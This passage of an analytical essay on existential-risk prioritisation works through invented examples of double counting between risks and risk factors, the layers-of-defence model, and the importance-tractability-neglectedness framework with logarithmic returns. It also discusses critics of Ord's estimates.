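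### Estimates for great power war

Ord estimates that great power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. He also thinks the threat of such a war drove most of the existential risk in the last century. The critics who compiled the open questions list both among the claims that the chapter supports poorly or not at all, though they allow that some of these claims may be intuitively plausible or have support elsewhere.

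Later researchers have tried to make the estimate more reliable, mostly by studying how often wars happen and how large they get. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) describes a rough estimate by Clare that the chance of an extinction-level war this century is just under 1%. Clare starts by assuming that wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths will keep breaking out about once every two years, as they have in the past.

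A longer treatment, 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three. It also considers a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, fitted to wars since 1816, in which any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. At that rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5%. The profile judges this too high on balance, because an extinction-level war would be more than a hundred times the size of the Second World War, far beyond the model's data, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before that point. Other errors make the estimate too low, since the data leave out civilian deaths and include nineteenth-century wars fought with cannons and horses. *Great power conflict* puts the risk of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at 0.05%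 to 2%.

That range covers only the risk "directly due to war". Ord's 1.7 points are his estimate for war as a risk factor, so they also include wars that humanity survives but that leave it worse at handling AI or engineered diseases. The range therefore can't be used to check his figure. If the direct risk were 0.5%, Ord's figure would imply that the indirect effects add about 1.2 points. A list with "war, direct: 0.5" on one line and "war, as a factor: 1.7" on another would count the direct part twice.

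The same profile contains a smaller overlap. It puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at around 0.01% over the next hundred years, and its guess is that half of this comes from escalation in a major conflict, so 0.005 percentage points belong under both nuclear weapons and war. Disagreement between estimates matters more here than double counting. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) cites a prediction of 1% for extinction through nuclear war this century, made by academics at a conference in Oxford. That is a hundred times the profile's figure, while counting a risk twice can at most double it.

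80,000 Hours also treats international tension as a risk factor, whether or not it leads to war. The superpowers never fought each other directly during the Cold War, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons for decades after signing the treaty that banned them. Tension therefore seems a better description of the danger than war alone. But tension is also one of the main causes of war, so most of war's contribution to risk is already included in tension's, and listing both without noting the overlap would count that part twice.

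### Why W can't simply join the list

The calculation for W uses the formula from the last section, with A and B at their new values.

| What disappears | Total risk left | Saved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.1% | 0 |
| W | 10.8% | 2.3 |
| B | 10.4% | 2.7 |
| W and B | 9.5% | 3.7 |

Removing W and removing B reduce the risk by 5.0 points when the separate reductions are added, but removing both reduces it by only 3.7. The 1.3-point difference is the part of B that runs through W. Removing either W or B prevents that part, so adding the separate reductions counts it twice. After B is removed, removing W reduces the risk by only 1.0 point, all of it from A.

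On a single list ordered by size, A would come first with 9.65 points, then B with 2.7, W with 2.3 and C with 0.44. Suppose a government can eliminate three items and works down this list. After it eliminates A and B, eliminating W gains nothing, because W could cause an existential catastrophe only through A or B. It should have eliminated C instead. The list was correct about each item on its own, so it would have served a government that could eliminate only one.

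A table with risks as rows and factors as columns makes the overlap visible. Each cell is in percentage points.

| Risk | Needs W | Doesn't need W | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Column total** | 2.5 | 11 | 13.5 |

These are plain sums, so the corner total is 13.5 rather than 13.1 and W's column total is 2.5 rather than 2.3. The row totals and the column totals each add up to 13.5 because they cover the same six cells. Adding A, B, C and W together gives 16 because it counts W's column twice.

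Health statisticians accept this kind of overlap. If a smoker dies of lung cancer, they include the death in the figures for both cancer and tobacco, with the understanding that both entries refer to the same death.

Existential risk lists are more prone to the error because the same item can be both a risk (a row) and a risk factor (a column). Ord lists unaligned AI as a risk, while *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats present and near-term AI as a factor. Both treatments are reasonable, but "AI" now has a row total and a column total that include the same cell. Nuclear war can also be both a risk and a factor. Published lists also mix risks and factors. For example, a 2026 expert study includes "competitive dynamics" among its risks.

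With more than one factor, the columns can overlap as well. Let V stand for weak international institutions, and suppose that 1 of B's 1.5 points in W's column also requires V. That point would appear in V's column too, because either peace or better institutions would be enough to prevent it. The row totals would still add up to 13.5, but the column totals would add up to more because they count that point twice. To avoid the overlap, the estimator would need separate columns for W alone, V alone, both and neither. Five factors would require 32 columns, so the table is practical only if there are few important risk factors, as Ord thinks is probably the case.

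Some cells may be negative. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that global interdependence can weaken resilience, although closer cooperation should help countries prevent a catastrophe. A single number for "more global integration" would be the benefit in some rows minus the harm in others, so it could be close to zero even if both were large.

### Three layers in one product

The layers-of-defence model breaks up a single row. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as

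p = c × g × e

where c, g and e are the chances of getting past prevention, response and resilience in turn, each given that the layers before it have failed. With c at 0.2, g at 0.1 and e at 0.05, the product is 0.001, or 0.1%.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk. Prevention that brings c down to 0.1 gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and so does cutting g to 0.05 or e to 0.025. But taking one percentage point off c lowers the risk by 0.005 points, while taking one point off e lowers it by 0.02, four times as much, because e is smaller and one point is a larger share of it. The paper therefore advises asking which probability people can halve most often with the resources they have.

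This answers one of the critics' open questions, about how a finding on a single stage should enter an ITN assessment. If a disease has a 50% chance of breaking out, a 90% chance of then spreading worldwide, and a one in 10,000 chance of then reaching everyone, its extinction risk is 0.0045%, and the assessor enters that figure under importance. The figure already includes the probability of each stage, so an assessor who then marks the disease down because it "scores poorly on endgame", or up because it spreads so well, counts the same fact twice.

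The critics also asked how to estimate the three probabilities, and there is no good answer. If each could be half or twice its stated value, the 0.1% in the example could be anything from 0.0125% to 0.8%. Splitting a risk into stages shows where the estimate relies on guesses, but it doesn't make those guesses more accurate.

### Which defences suit which risk

To help people find ways of strengthening each layer, the paper sorts risks into classes, one set for each layer.

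| Layer | Classes of risk |
|---|---|
| Prevention: how does it start? | **Natural.** From the acts of a few people: **unseen** (nobody foresaw the harm), **accident** (foreseen but not intended), **malicious** (intended). From the acts of many: **latent** (they don't know of the harm), **commons** (they know but fail to coordinate), **conflict** (they mean to do harm) |
| Response: how does it become global? | **Large** (global from the outset), **leverage** (grows in a few big steps), **cascading** (grows in many small ones) |
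| Resilience: how does it finish everyone? | Directly: **ubiquity** (it is everywhere), **vector** (people carry it with them), **agency** (someone hunts for survivors). Indirectly: **habitat** (the environment can't support people), **capability** (society loses an ability it needs to survive) |

Every risk belongs to one class in each row. An engineered virus released by terrorists is a malicious, cascading and vector risk, which suggests countering extremism, detecting outbreaks early and preparing isolated refuges, respectively. Two nuclear wars can need different defences. If a false alarm starts the war and its smoke ruins harvests for years, the war is an accident in origin and a habitat risk in its final stage. If a proxy war escalates into nuclear war and civilisation never recovers, the war is a conflict in origin and a capability risk in its final stage. Better warning systems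 help mainly with the first war, and diplomacy mainly with the second.

The classes also show where a single project applies to several rows of the earlier table. Restricting access to dangerous information could reduce many malicious risks, whatever the weapon. A self-sufficient refuge helps against both vector and habitat risks, although the paper cites an argument that new refuges would add little to the world's existing submarines, shelters and isolated peoples.

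Risk factors also act through the layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that extinction can become less likely only if some particular risk becomes less likely to get past at least one layer. A risk factor must therefore change at least one of c, g and e. A war that doubled e in the example would double the risk to 0.2%, and one that raised c, g and e by a quarter each would have nearly the same effect (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.95). Weak resilience across all risks is itself a risk factor, so an estimator who has already put a high e in every row would count it twice by adding a line for "poor resilience".

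A catastrophe that humanity survives can weaken the layers of defence against later threats. The paper illustrates this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so much traffic to this one that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly cause extinction by themselves, but argues that a civilisation that avoids or deals with them will be far better placed to meet a threat that could.

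Such sequences are easy to count twice. In the proxy-war example, the survivors die in a later disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. The paper classes this as a nuclear risk. A pandemic specialist who imagines the later disaster as a plague may, in good faith, count the same scenario under pandemics. It should occupy only one cell in the table, either in the plague row and the war column or the other way round, as long as everyone follows the same convention.

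### When strengthening all three layers is bad advice

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three of prevention, response and resilience. They reason that each layer has diminishing returns, so once its easy opportunities are taken, money spent on another layer does as much good.

Suppose, for example, that the first halving of c costs $10m, the first halving of g $20m and the first halving of e $40m, and that each further halving in a layer costs twice as much as the last. With $170m, a funder can afford three halvings of c, two of g and one of e, which together cut the risk by a factor of 64. Spending only on prevention (c) buys four halvings for $150m, which cut the risk by a factor of 16, and the remaining $20m is too little for a fifth.

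But with $30m, resilience should get nothing, because its first halving costs more than the whole budget and the money buys more in the other layers. The paper says that defence in depth tends to be best only if the total budget is relatively large, so it is advice for a government or for the world. A donor with $1m should find out what others are funding and fill the biggest gap.

The advice also depends on how fast returns diminish. If every halving of c cost $10m, no matter how many came before, a budget of any size should go entirely to prevention. I know of no evidence that halvings stay that cheap for long, but there is little evidence about their cost in general.

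Sometimes one layer can't be strengthened much. A large asteroid that hits the Earth is almost certain to cause a global catastrophe, so g is close to 1, and nobody has a promising way to reduce it. The paper recommends spending on finding and deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies, but not on the middle layer.

A more awkward difficulty is that the layers interact, as the paper acknowledges in general terms. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment. The halving rule assumes that c and e stay the same when g falls, and they may not. For the earlier risk with g at 0.1 and e at 0.05, suppose that half of the catastrophes that become global are of an ordinary kind that never causes extinction, and half are of a severe kind that does so one time in ten. A better response that stops all the ordinary ones from becoming global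 halves g to 0.05. But the remaining global catastrophes are all severe, so e rises to 0.1 and the probability of extinction stays at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, even though the response may have saved a great many lives.

The third layer, resilience, is hard to treat as a single defence against many risks. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places are most resilient to global catastrophes, finds none that is resilient to all kinds. Australia does best across the scenarios, but even there, continued trade and international cooperation are essential. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good governance and decentralisation all tend to help, but many of these factors conflict, and what helps a country through the immediate impact may hurt it in the long run. People who favour broad resilience because nobody can foresee the next risk therefore still have to choose which kind to strengthen,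 and strengthening one can mean neglecting another.

And for any part of A that would end in a stable dystopia, food stores and refuges would be beside the point.

### Ranking projects or keeping two lists

One of two workable ways to avoid the double counting is to rank projects, instead of risks and factors, by their total effect on all risks. The four invented projects below each cost $1m a year. The figures are percentage points of total risk, after a small correction for centuries in which another risk would have struck anyway.

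| Project | Through A | Through B | Through C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety: removes a thousandth of B | 0 | 0.0027 | 0 | 0.0027 |
| Crisis hotline: removes a thousandth of W's effect | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0 | 0.0023 |
| Refuges: remove a ten-thousandth of every risk | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.00004 | 0.0013 |
| Average work on C | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

The hotline would look much worse if the estimator filed it under B and forgot A. Because each project has one line and each effect appears in one cell, it no longer matters whether the hotline is classed as work on a risk, a factor or a layer. At this scale the projects' totals can also be added. Funding both the laboratory programme and the hotline gives almost exactly 0.005 points, because each leaves nearly all of B for the other to reduce. The 1.3-point gap appeared only when B and W were removed entirely.

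This method requires many guesses, because every project needs an estimate for every risk. The indirect effects are the hardest to estimate reliably, and they also leave room for the motivated reasoning that worried Ord, since a supporter of almost any good cause can enter a small positive number for every risk. A sensible precaution is to require an explanation of which layer of defence the project strengthens and how, and to enter zero if there isn't one. This will be unfair to some broad projects. As before, a list of projects is also little help to a student choosing a field.

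The other way is to publish two lists, one of risks and one of factors, with a warning not to add across them. This keeps the broad picture that the student needs. It also lets readers compare individual items. B, at 2.7 points, is slightly larger than W, at 2.3, so a government able to remove only one of them should choose B. But two lists don't provide the single ranking that people wanted. Two teams, each working from its own list, could also both take credit for the 1.3 points that B and W share, and items within the factor list can still overlap, as war and tension do.

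The ranking of projects is better for allocating money, because its errors lie in the estimates, which people can dispute, rather than in the arithmetic. Two lists are better for describing the dangers, ideally with the table that connects them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether reducing specific risks, clusters of risks or underlying factors does the most good at the margin, and the answer may often be a combination. For instance, 80,000 Hours sees particular promise in people who understand both geopolitics and the risks from advanced AI. Their work fits in a single cell of the table but would not appear in either list.

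## Bringing in tractability and neglectedness

The marginal values of A, B and C given earlier came from dividing the fall in each risk by its cost. ITN reaches the same figures by multiplying three ratios, which 80,000 Hours defines as follows:

importance = good done / share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollars

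In the product, "share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value.

Eliminating risk A would be worth 10 percentage points. Doubling spending on it, a 100% increase, would remove 2% of the risk. A already receives $500m, so an extra $1m is a 0.2% increase. That extra $1m would therefore be worth 10 × 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.0004 percentage points.

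| Risk | Importance (points for the whole risk) | Tractability (share removed by doubling) | Neglectedness ($1m as a share of spending) | Fall in risk per extra $1m (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.0010 |
| A | 10 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.0004 |
| B | 3 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.00015 |

Ranking by size alone gave the order A, B, C, but ITN gives C, A, B. C is a twentieth the size of A, but it is five times as tractable and ten times as neglected, so an extra million dollars achieves two and a half times as much on C as on A. B drops to last because its budget is so large that an extra million adds only a thousandth to it.

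*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this decomposition assumes nothing about the world, because the three ratios multiply to the right answer by definition. It becomes a prediction only if we assume that importance and tractability stay the same as spending grows. Each extra dollar then achieves an amount proportional to 1/R, where R is current spending, so total progress is proportional to the logarithm of R. Under these logarithmic returns, the first extra million spent on any of the three risks achieves about 1.44 (1/ln 2) times as much as the average million in the doubling.

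### Problems of unknown difficulty

In a series of essays from around 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect logarithmic returns. He considered one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Spending on such a problem achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, D, at which point the problem is completely solved. If we knew D, a graph of success against spending would be a single step. Because we don't, we have to consider many possible thresholds, and the expected chance of success rises gradually with spending.

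The shape of the slope depends on what ignorance looks like. Somebody with no idea of the order of magnitude should think D about as likely to lie between $10m and $20m as between $1bn and $2bn. Cotton-Barratt therefore treats every doubling between a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y, as equally likely to contain D. The chance that a total of z dollars is enough is then

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

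Suppose x is $10m and y is $10bn. Going from x to y takes almost exactly ten doublings, so each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The first doubling costs $10m and the last about $5bn, for the same gain. The value of an extra dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

If the world has spent $1bn on this problem without solving it, D must lie between $1bn and $10bn, and the next doubling of spending has a 30% chance of success. So tractability rises as spending approaches the upper limit, even though people use this model to justify treating it as constant. The upper limit is a guess, so it would be unwise to put much weight on this rise.

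In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt derives the value of extra research as kB/z, where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, z is total spending so far and k reflects the chance of success. These correspond to importance, neglectedness and tractability, although he had not set out to reproduce ITN. For fusion, he supposes that yearly spending is $5bn, that a solution would be worth $1,000bn a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its current level. Using a version of the formula for growing fields, which takes yearly spending instead, he estimates that each extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit. If the 50% chance required ten thousand times current total spending, the benefit would still be $11, because the formula uses only the logarithm of that multiple. He concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors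 if a solution is possible and might be easy.

His z is total spending to date, whereas the table above uses yearly spending. The two are interchangeable only when fields have grown at similar rates. A field whose budget has grown by 10% a year for a long time has spent about eleven times its current yearly budget in total, while one growing by 50% a year has spent three times its current budget. A young field can therefore be more neglected than its yearly spending suggests.

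The model fits some problems badly. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1m to $2m still could not have helped much, because neither sum would pay to vaccinate billions of people, but increasing it from $100bn to $200bn might have. The known cost of a repetitive task, such as vaccination, sets a minimum for D. A slow but reliable method can set a maximum, and the chance of success then jumps when spending reaches it.

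Data on whole fields offer some evidence for logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as expected if returns are logarithmic. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though it may have other causes. But Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted leading contributors to scientific fields, found logarithmic behaviour only in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. With square-root returns, a field with a hundredth of another's budget offers ten times the marginal value, other things equal, rather than the hundred times implied by logarithmic returns. Much work on existential risk is young, so ITN may overstate the advantage of its smallest fields. None of these studies measured a reduction in the risk of catastrophe,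 and it is hard to see how one could.

Treating D as known causes a different error. Suppose the rest of the world will spend $1bn on a safety problem before some deadline, a group can add $100m, and its best guess is that the problem needs $1.05bn. The group's money then seems to decide whether the problem is solved. But if D could lie anywhere from $10m to $100bn, with each doubling equally likely, the extra $100m raises the chance of success by only about 1 percentage point. Even a narrow range of $500m to $2bn gives an increase of only about 7 points. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends "moderate fatalism", meaning that a contributor will probably not make the difference but may still have good reason to contribute. A 1% chance of averting a catastrophe could be well worth $100m.

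### How much tractability can vary

If returns are logarithmic, tractability may vary only within a limited range. 80,000 Hours' scoring scales allowed importance to vary by eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness by six and tractability by four. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, argues that tractability usually varies by only two or three orders of magnitude among problems people seriously consider.

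Kwa starts from a baseline problem, 10% of which is solved by doubling the resources spent on it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to be 10% solved. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that, and gives the example of starting a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems should therefore have a tractability between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range. If one cause is 300 times larger than another, suggesting that the smaller one might be 100 times as tractable is a very strong claim.

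The argument assumes that returns are logarithmic, that the problem can be solved in principle, and that people have some idea of how to approach it. Clearing a pile of rubbish from a yard doesn't meet the first assumption, since each extra dollar removes about the same amount until none is left. Teleportation doesn't meet the other two, because it may be physically impossible and nobody would know where to start.

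The hundredfold limit on tractability is useful when risks differ greatly in size. By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics are about 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, so a hundredfold advantage in tractability would not be enough to put natural pandemics ahead, although neglectedness still could. The limit is much less useful for the three invented risks, because differences in tractability within that range could put any of them first. If all three were equally tractable, A would come first, with C at half its marginal value and B at about a seventh. C leads in the table only because it is five times as tractable as A, and anything more than twice would have been enough. B would overtake A if it were more than about seven times as tractable.

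Estimators can also easily misuse the range by widening a problem. Suppose somebody redefines C to include a neighbouring danger that has a 9.5% chance and no funding, and that nobody knows how to reduce. The wider C has a chance of about 10% and still receives $50m. Doubling that money removes the same 0.05 points as before, so its true tractability is 0.5%. An estimator who assumes that tractability never falls below 1% would score the wider C at 0.002 points per million, twice the correct figure, even though the extra money would fund the same work. This mistake is more likely with broad, vaguely described problems because they usually contain parts that nobody can influence.

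### Equal effort and the odds

In an endnote to *The Precipice*, Ord suggests another way to estimate tractability from very little information. His heuristic is that changing the odds of something by a given factor takes about the same resources, wherever the odds start. A risk with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. The table shows what happens when the same effort halves the odds of four different risks.

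| Risk before | Risk after halving the odds | Fall (points) | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.01 |

For small changes in the odds, the fall in probability is proportional to p(1 − p), the slope of the curve that converts the logarithm of the odds into a probability. Effort therefore reduces risk most when the probability is 50%. Two people can agree that a piece of research would halve the odds of catastrophe and still disagree about its value. If one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 99%, the research lowers the first estimate by about 9 percentage points and the second by only one.

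Dividing p(1 − p) by p gives the share of the risk that the effort removes, which is 1 − p. This is 0.99 for a 1% risk and 0.90 for a 10% risk, so the heuristic makes all small risks almost equally tractable. It slightly penalises larger risks, but when risks are independent, reducing one by a given amount lowers total risk in proportion to 1/(1 − p), which exactly cancels the penalty. Equal effort on A, B and C therefore lowers total risk in the ratio 10 : 3 : 0.5.

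The order depends on what counts as equal effort. If it means an equal number of dollars, neglectedness no longer enters the calculation and the order is again A, B, C. If it means an equal percentage increase in spending, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, we also have to divide by each risk's budget, and the order becomes A, C, B.

The support for the heuristic is mainly mathematical. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, looked for a scale on which each step down would deserve the same resources, and was not sure that one exists. Log-odds are convenient for statisticians, but as Howes notes, that doesn't make them realistic. They do agree with the earlier rule about halving layers of defence, because when a risk is small, halving the chance of getting past any layer halves the odds almost exactly.

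The heuristic also needs a single value for p, and uncertainty about p lowers what effort can be expected to achieve. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two campaigns to get a bill through a city council. In one, the members are undecided. In the other, they will follow the mayor, who has already chosen a side, though the campaigners don't know which. The bill has an even chance in both cases, but lobbying the members seems more worthwhile in the first. In the underlying model, the expected gain from a unit of effort is proportional to

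p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p

where p̄ is the average estimate. If A's true risk is certainly 10%, this is 0.09. If there is one chance in nine that the risk is 82% and otherwise it is 1%, the average is still 10% but the expression falls to about 0.025. That is below the 0.029 for a B known to be 3%, so a dollar would do more good on B if a dollar shifted the odds of each equally.

Forethought applied the model to the chance that humanity, if it survives, achieves a mostly great future. Uncertainty about that chance reduced the expected gain by about 60%, a substantial reduction but smaller than many differences in neglectedness. The model assumes that effort changes the odds by the same factor whatever the true risk. Its creators warn that this factor varies enormously from one problem to another, so the model can adjust an estimate of tractability but can't replace one.

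### The estimates Ord didn't make

The Red Team critics thought Ord should have said much more about tractability. He devotes most of a long part of the book to the probabilities of the risks, and warns that probabilities alone are not enough to decide which risks deserve the most attention, but he hardly estimates tractability. When it is unknown, he divides resources in proportion to the risks by default.

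The critics could think of good reasons for this. Ord might have been using ITN as a loose guide, found probabilities easier to estimate, or expected research on tractability to produce much the same vague answer for every risk. They objected that he didn't explain which reason applied, when so much depended on it.

They also doubted that the answers would be the same. They argued that scientists understand biological risk fairly well, and that most of the obstacles to reducing it are matters of engineering, regulation and policy. But nobody had a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, and specialists disagreed about when powerful systems would arrive and how quickly they would improve. The critics took this uncertainty as a reason to give more weight to the possibility that AI risk is very hard to reduce.

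Cotton-Barratt's model partly supports the critics. Suppose the difficulty of making AI safe could lie anywhere in a range of six orders of magnitude, and the difficulty of preventing engineered pandemics anywhere in a range of two. If current spending is near the bottom of each range, doubling it has about a 5% chance of success for AI and 15% for pandemics. These widths are invented, but the threefold difference in chances exactly offsets the difference between Ord's risk estimates of one in 10 for AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics, so neglectedness would decide the order. The critics' complaint therefore matters even if tractability varies far less than Kwa's range allows.

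However, a well-understood problem can still be expensive to solve, and a problem whose difficulty is very uncertain may turn out to be easy. The critics suggested a plausible direction for the difference but did not estimate its size.

### Estimating the effect of money directly

John Halstead thinks effective altruists rely on ITN far too much. On 80,000 Hours' definitions, anyone who knows all three ratios already knows what an extra $1m would achieve, so he asks why they would calculate neglectedness separately. He argues that people should estimate the effect of money directly where they can, because that is what they care about. They then don't have to measure the whole problem and everyone else's spending on it, or assume that returns diminish.

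One of his examples is Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20bn system for finding and deflecting asteroids would do as much good as saving a life for every $2.50 spent. The calculation doesn't require a figure for the world's existing spending on asteroids. Another example comes from the economist Lant Pritchett, who puts the cost of all the world's economists over fifty years at about $300bn and the extra output from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. If the economists made that change 4 percentage points more likely, they produced more value per dollar than a well-tested programme of direct aid to poor households. Defining the total size of "the problem of economic growth" would only have complicated this argument.

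For a specific project, Halstead is clearly right. The laboratory safety programme in the invented example removes a thousandth of B for $1m a year, and B's $1,000m budget does not affect that result. But the calculation needs an estimate of how much of the risk the project removes, and often nobody can provide one. Halstead accepts that ITN is useful in such cases because it lets people make progress with rougher information.

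Defenders of ITN reply that the cancelling terms are an advantage. Good done per dollar is hard to estimate in one step, and because the terms cancel, three easier estimates are guaranteed to cover everything that matters. Separate estimates are also easier to check. An accountant can examine C's $50m budget, forecasters can debate its 0.5% risk, and people who work on C can judge whether doubling the budget would remove a tenth of the risk. A critic who rejects the final 0.001 can identify which estimate they dispute.

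A quantity that cancels out is still useful if people can estimate the ratios on either side of it more easily than the final answer. For example, a driver can multiply kilometres per hour by hours to find how far the car has gone, even though the hours cancel. *Against neglectedness* dismisses the cancelling terms as decoration, and says one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*. This seems too harsh, because ratios involving dragons would not be easier to estimate than the final answer.

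The essay has better arguments against assuming that crowded fields offer little. Early groundwork can make later work more valuable, and large problems should run out of easy opportunities more slowly than small ones. Charities also often don't take the best opportunities first. The author counted four charities, out of 76 on a UK list of animal charities, that seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists would consider the most important near-term problem in animal welfare. A well-funded field can therefore still have excellent opportunities. The essay criticises 80,000 Hours for treating the roughly $8bn a year that the US government spent on climate change as a reason, in itself, not to work on climate change.

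These are good reasons to estimate tractability separately for each field, and to raise the estimate where cheap opportunities remain, but they don't show that existing spending is irrelevant. The essay also argues that returns needn't diminish when nearly all the value comes at the end, as with a vaccine, because every contribution is equally necessary. That is true if people know how much work the vaccine needs and somebody will finish it, but if the amount of work is unknown, the expected returns still diminish, for the reason Cotton-Barratt gives.

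Multiplying separate estimates has a less obvious weakness, which favours Halstead. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates it with two puzzles, one of which is assigned to a player by coin toss. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success of about one half values an hour's attempt at $250, but it is worth less than $1 because the large prize comes only with the hard puzzle.

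The same thing could happen to A. Suppose it is equally likely to be a 19% risk with a tractability of 0.2% or a 1% risk with a tractability of 3.8%. The averages are still 10% and 2%, which gave 0.0004 points per million. But doubling the money would remove only 0.038 points in either case, or 0.00008 per million, and A would drop from second place to last. Anyone who suspects that a risk is large only if it is also hard to reduce should calculate each case separately and average the results.

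Another approach avoids estimating tractability. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model in which policymakers have already divided their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good by their own standards, since otherwise they could do more good by moving money. A philanthropist who cares more about the distant future can then look for risks whose long-run harm is largest relative to the short-run harm that policymakers count. This requires governments to be very good at comparing risks. They spend so little on the Biological Weapons Convention that they have probably not equalised their marginal returns.

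### Counting neglectedness twice

The most common mistake in using ITN is probably to count a risk's neglectedness twice. An assessor gives C a high score for neglectedness because few people work on it, and then a high score for tractability for the same reason, assuming that plenty of easy opportunities must remain.

The mistake often begins when an assessor asks how much of a risk an extra $1m would remove. For A the answer is 0.004%, which already reflects A's budget. Multiplying it by A's 10 points gives the correct 0.0004. If the assessor treats the 0.004% as tractability and also divides by spending, they count the budget twice. C then appears to be 25 times as good as A, instead of 2.5 times.

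That exaggeration doesn't change the order here, but it could in other cases. If C's tractability were 3% instead of 10%, an extra million would remove 0.0003 points and C would belong below A. Counting C's small budget twice would still put it ahead of A by a factor of 7.5. The same double counting could happen with Forethought's model, because its measure of what a unit of effort achieves already includes neglectedness.

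The safest question is "What share of this risk would doubling the world's spending on it remove?" Under logarithmic returns, the answer shouldn't depend on the current budget. An assessor who gives C a higher figure should have a reason other than its small budget, such as weaker political opposition or an untried technique. Sometimes a small budget is a reason for a lower figure. Somebody who looked into adapting to extreme heat found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to send a donation.

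The spending figure must also cover the same work as the other two terms. C's $50m might include only organisations that use C's name, while governments spend another $450m on general precautions that also reduce C. If the experts who gave the 10% estimate were imagining that all this work doubled, the correct divisor is $500m. An extra million then removes 0.0001 points, and C moves from the top of the list to the bottom.

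## Allowing for when and how suddenly a risk arrives

The ITN scores for A, B and C divide by this year's spending, which assumes that spending will stay the same until the risk strikes. This is a poor assumption for a distant risk, because other people will have decades to notice it and act. The value of a dollar given today depends on how much everyone will have spent by the time the risk strikes. Ord's "soon, sudden, sharp" criteria are most useful as clues to that total.

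### What the three signs predict

If a risk is soon, few people will have the chance to work on it first, so the total stays small.

If a risk unfolds suddenly, extra spending after it begins comes too late to help. Suppose the world spends $10bn on risk B before it begins, and B then takes several years to unfold, during which governments spend another $90bn. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar given today counts as part of a $100bn total. If B were over in a week, governments would not have time to spend the $90bn, and the same dollar would be worth ten times as much. But suddenness also rules out some ways of reducing a risk, so a very sudden risk can be urgent and still have low tractability.

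A sharp risk comes without smaller disasters that might prompt the public to spend more. How much this matters depends on how well such disasters work as warnings. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* lists conditions that a useful warning must meet, such as coming early enough for people to respond and doing its visible harm over a short time. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that shocks make people act sensibly, and argues that humanity would probably use a warning well only if people were already worried.

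Suppose a warning would multiply later spending on a risk by ten, but there is only a one in four chance that it comes in time and people respond well. The possibility of a warning then lowers the value of a dollar spent today by about 23%, because the dollar keeps its full value in three cases out of four. Using expected spending, which is 3.25 times the present level, would overstate the loss at about 70%. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, notes that the quantity to average is one divided by total resources, rather than the resources themselves. A risk that might come with a warning should therefore get only slightly less priority than one that comes without warning, unless the warning is dependable.

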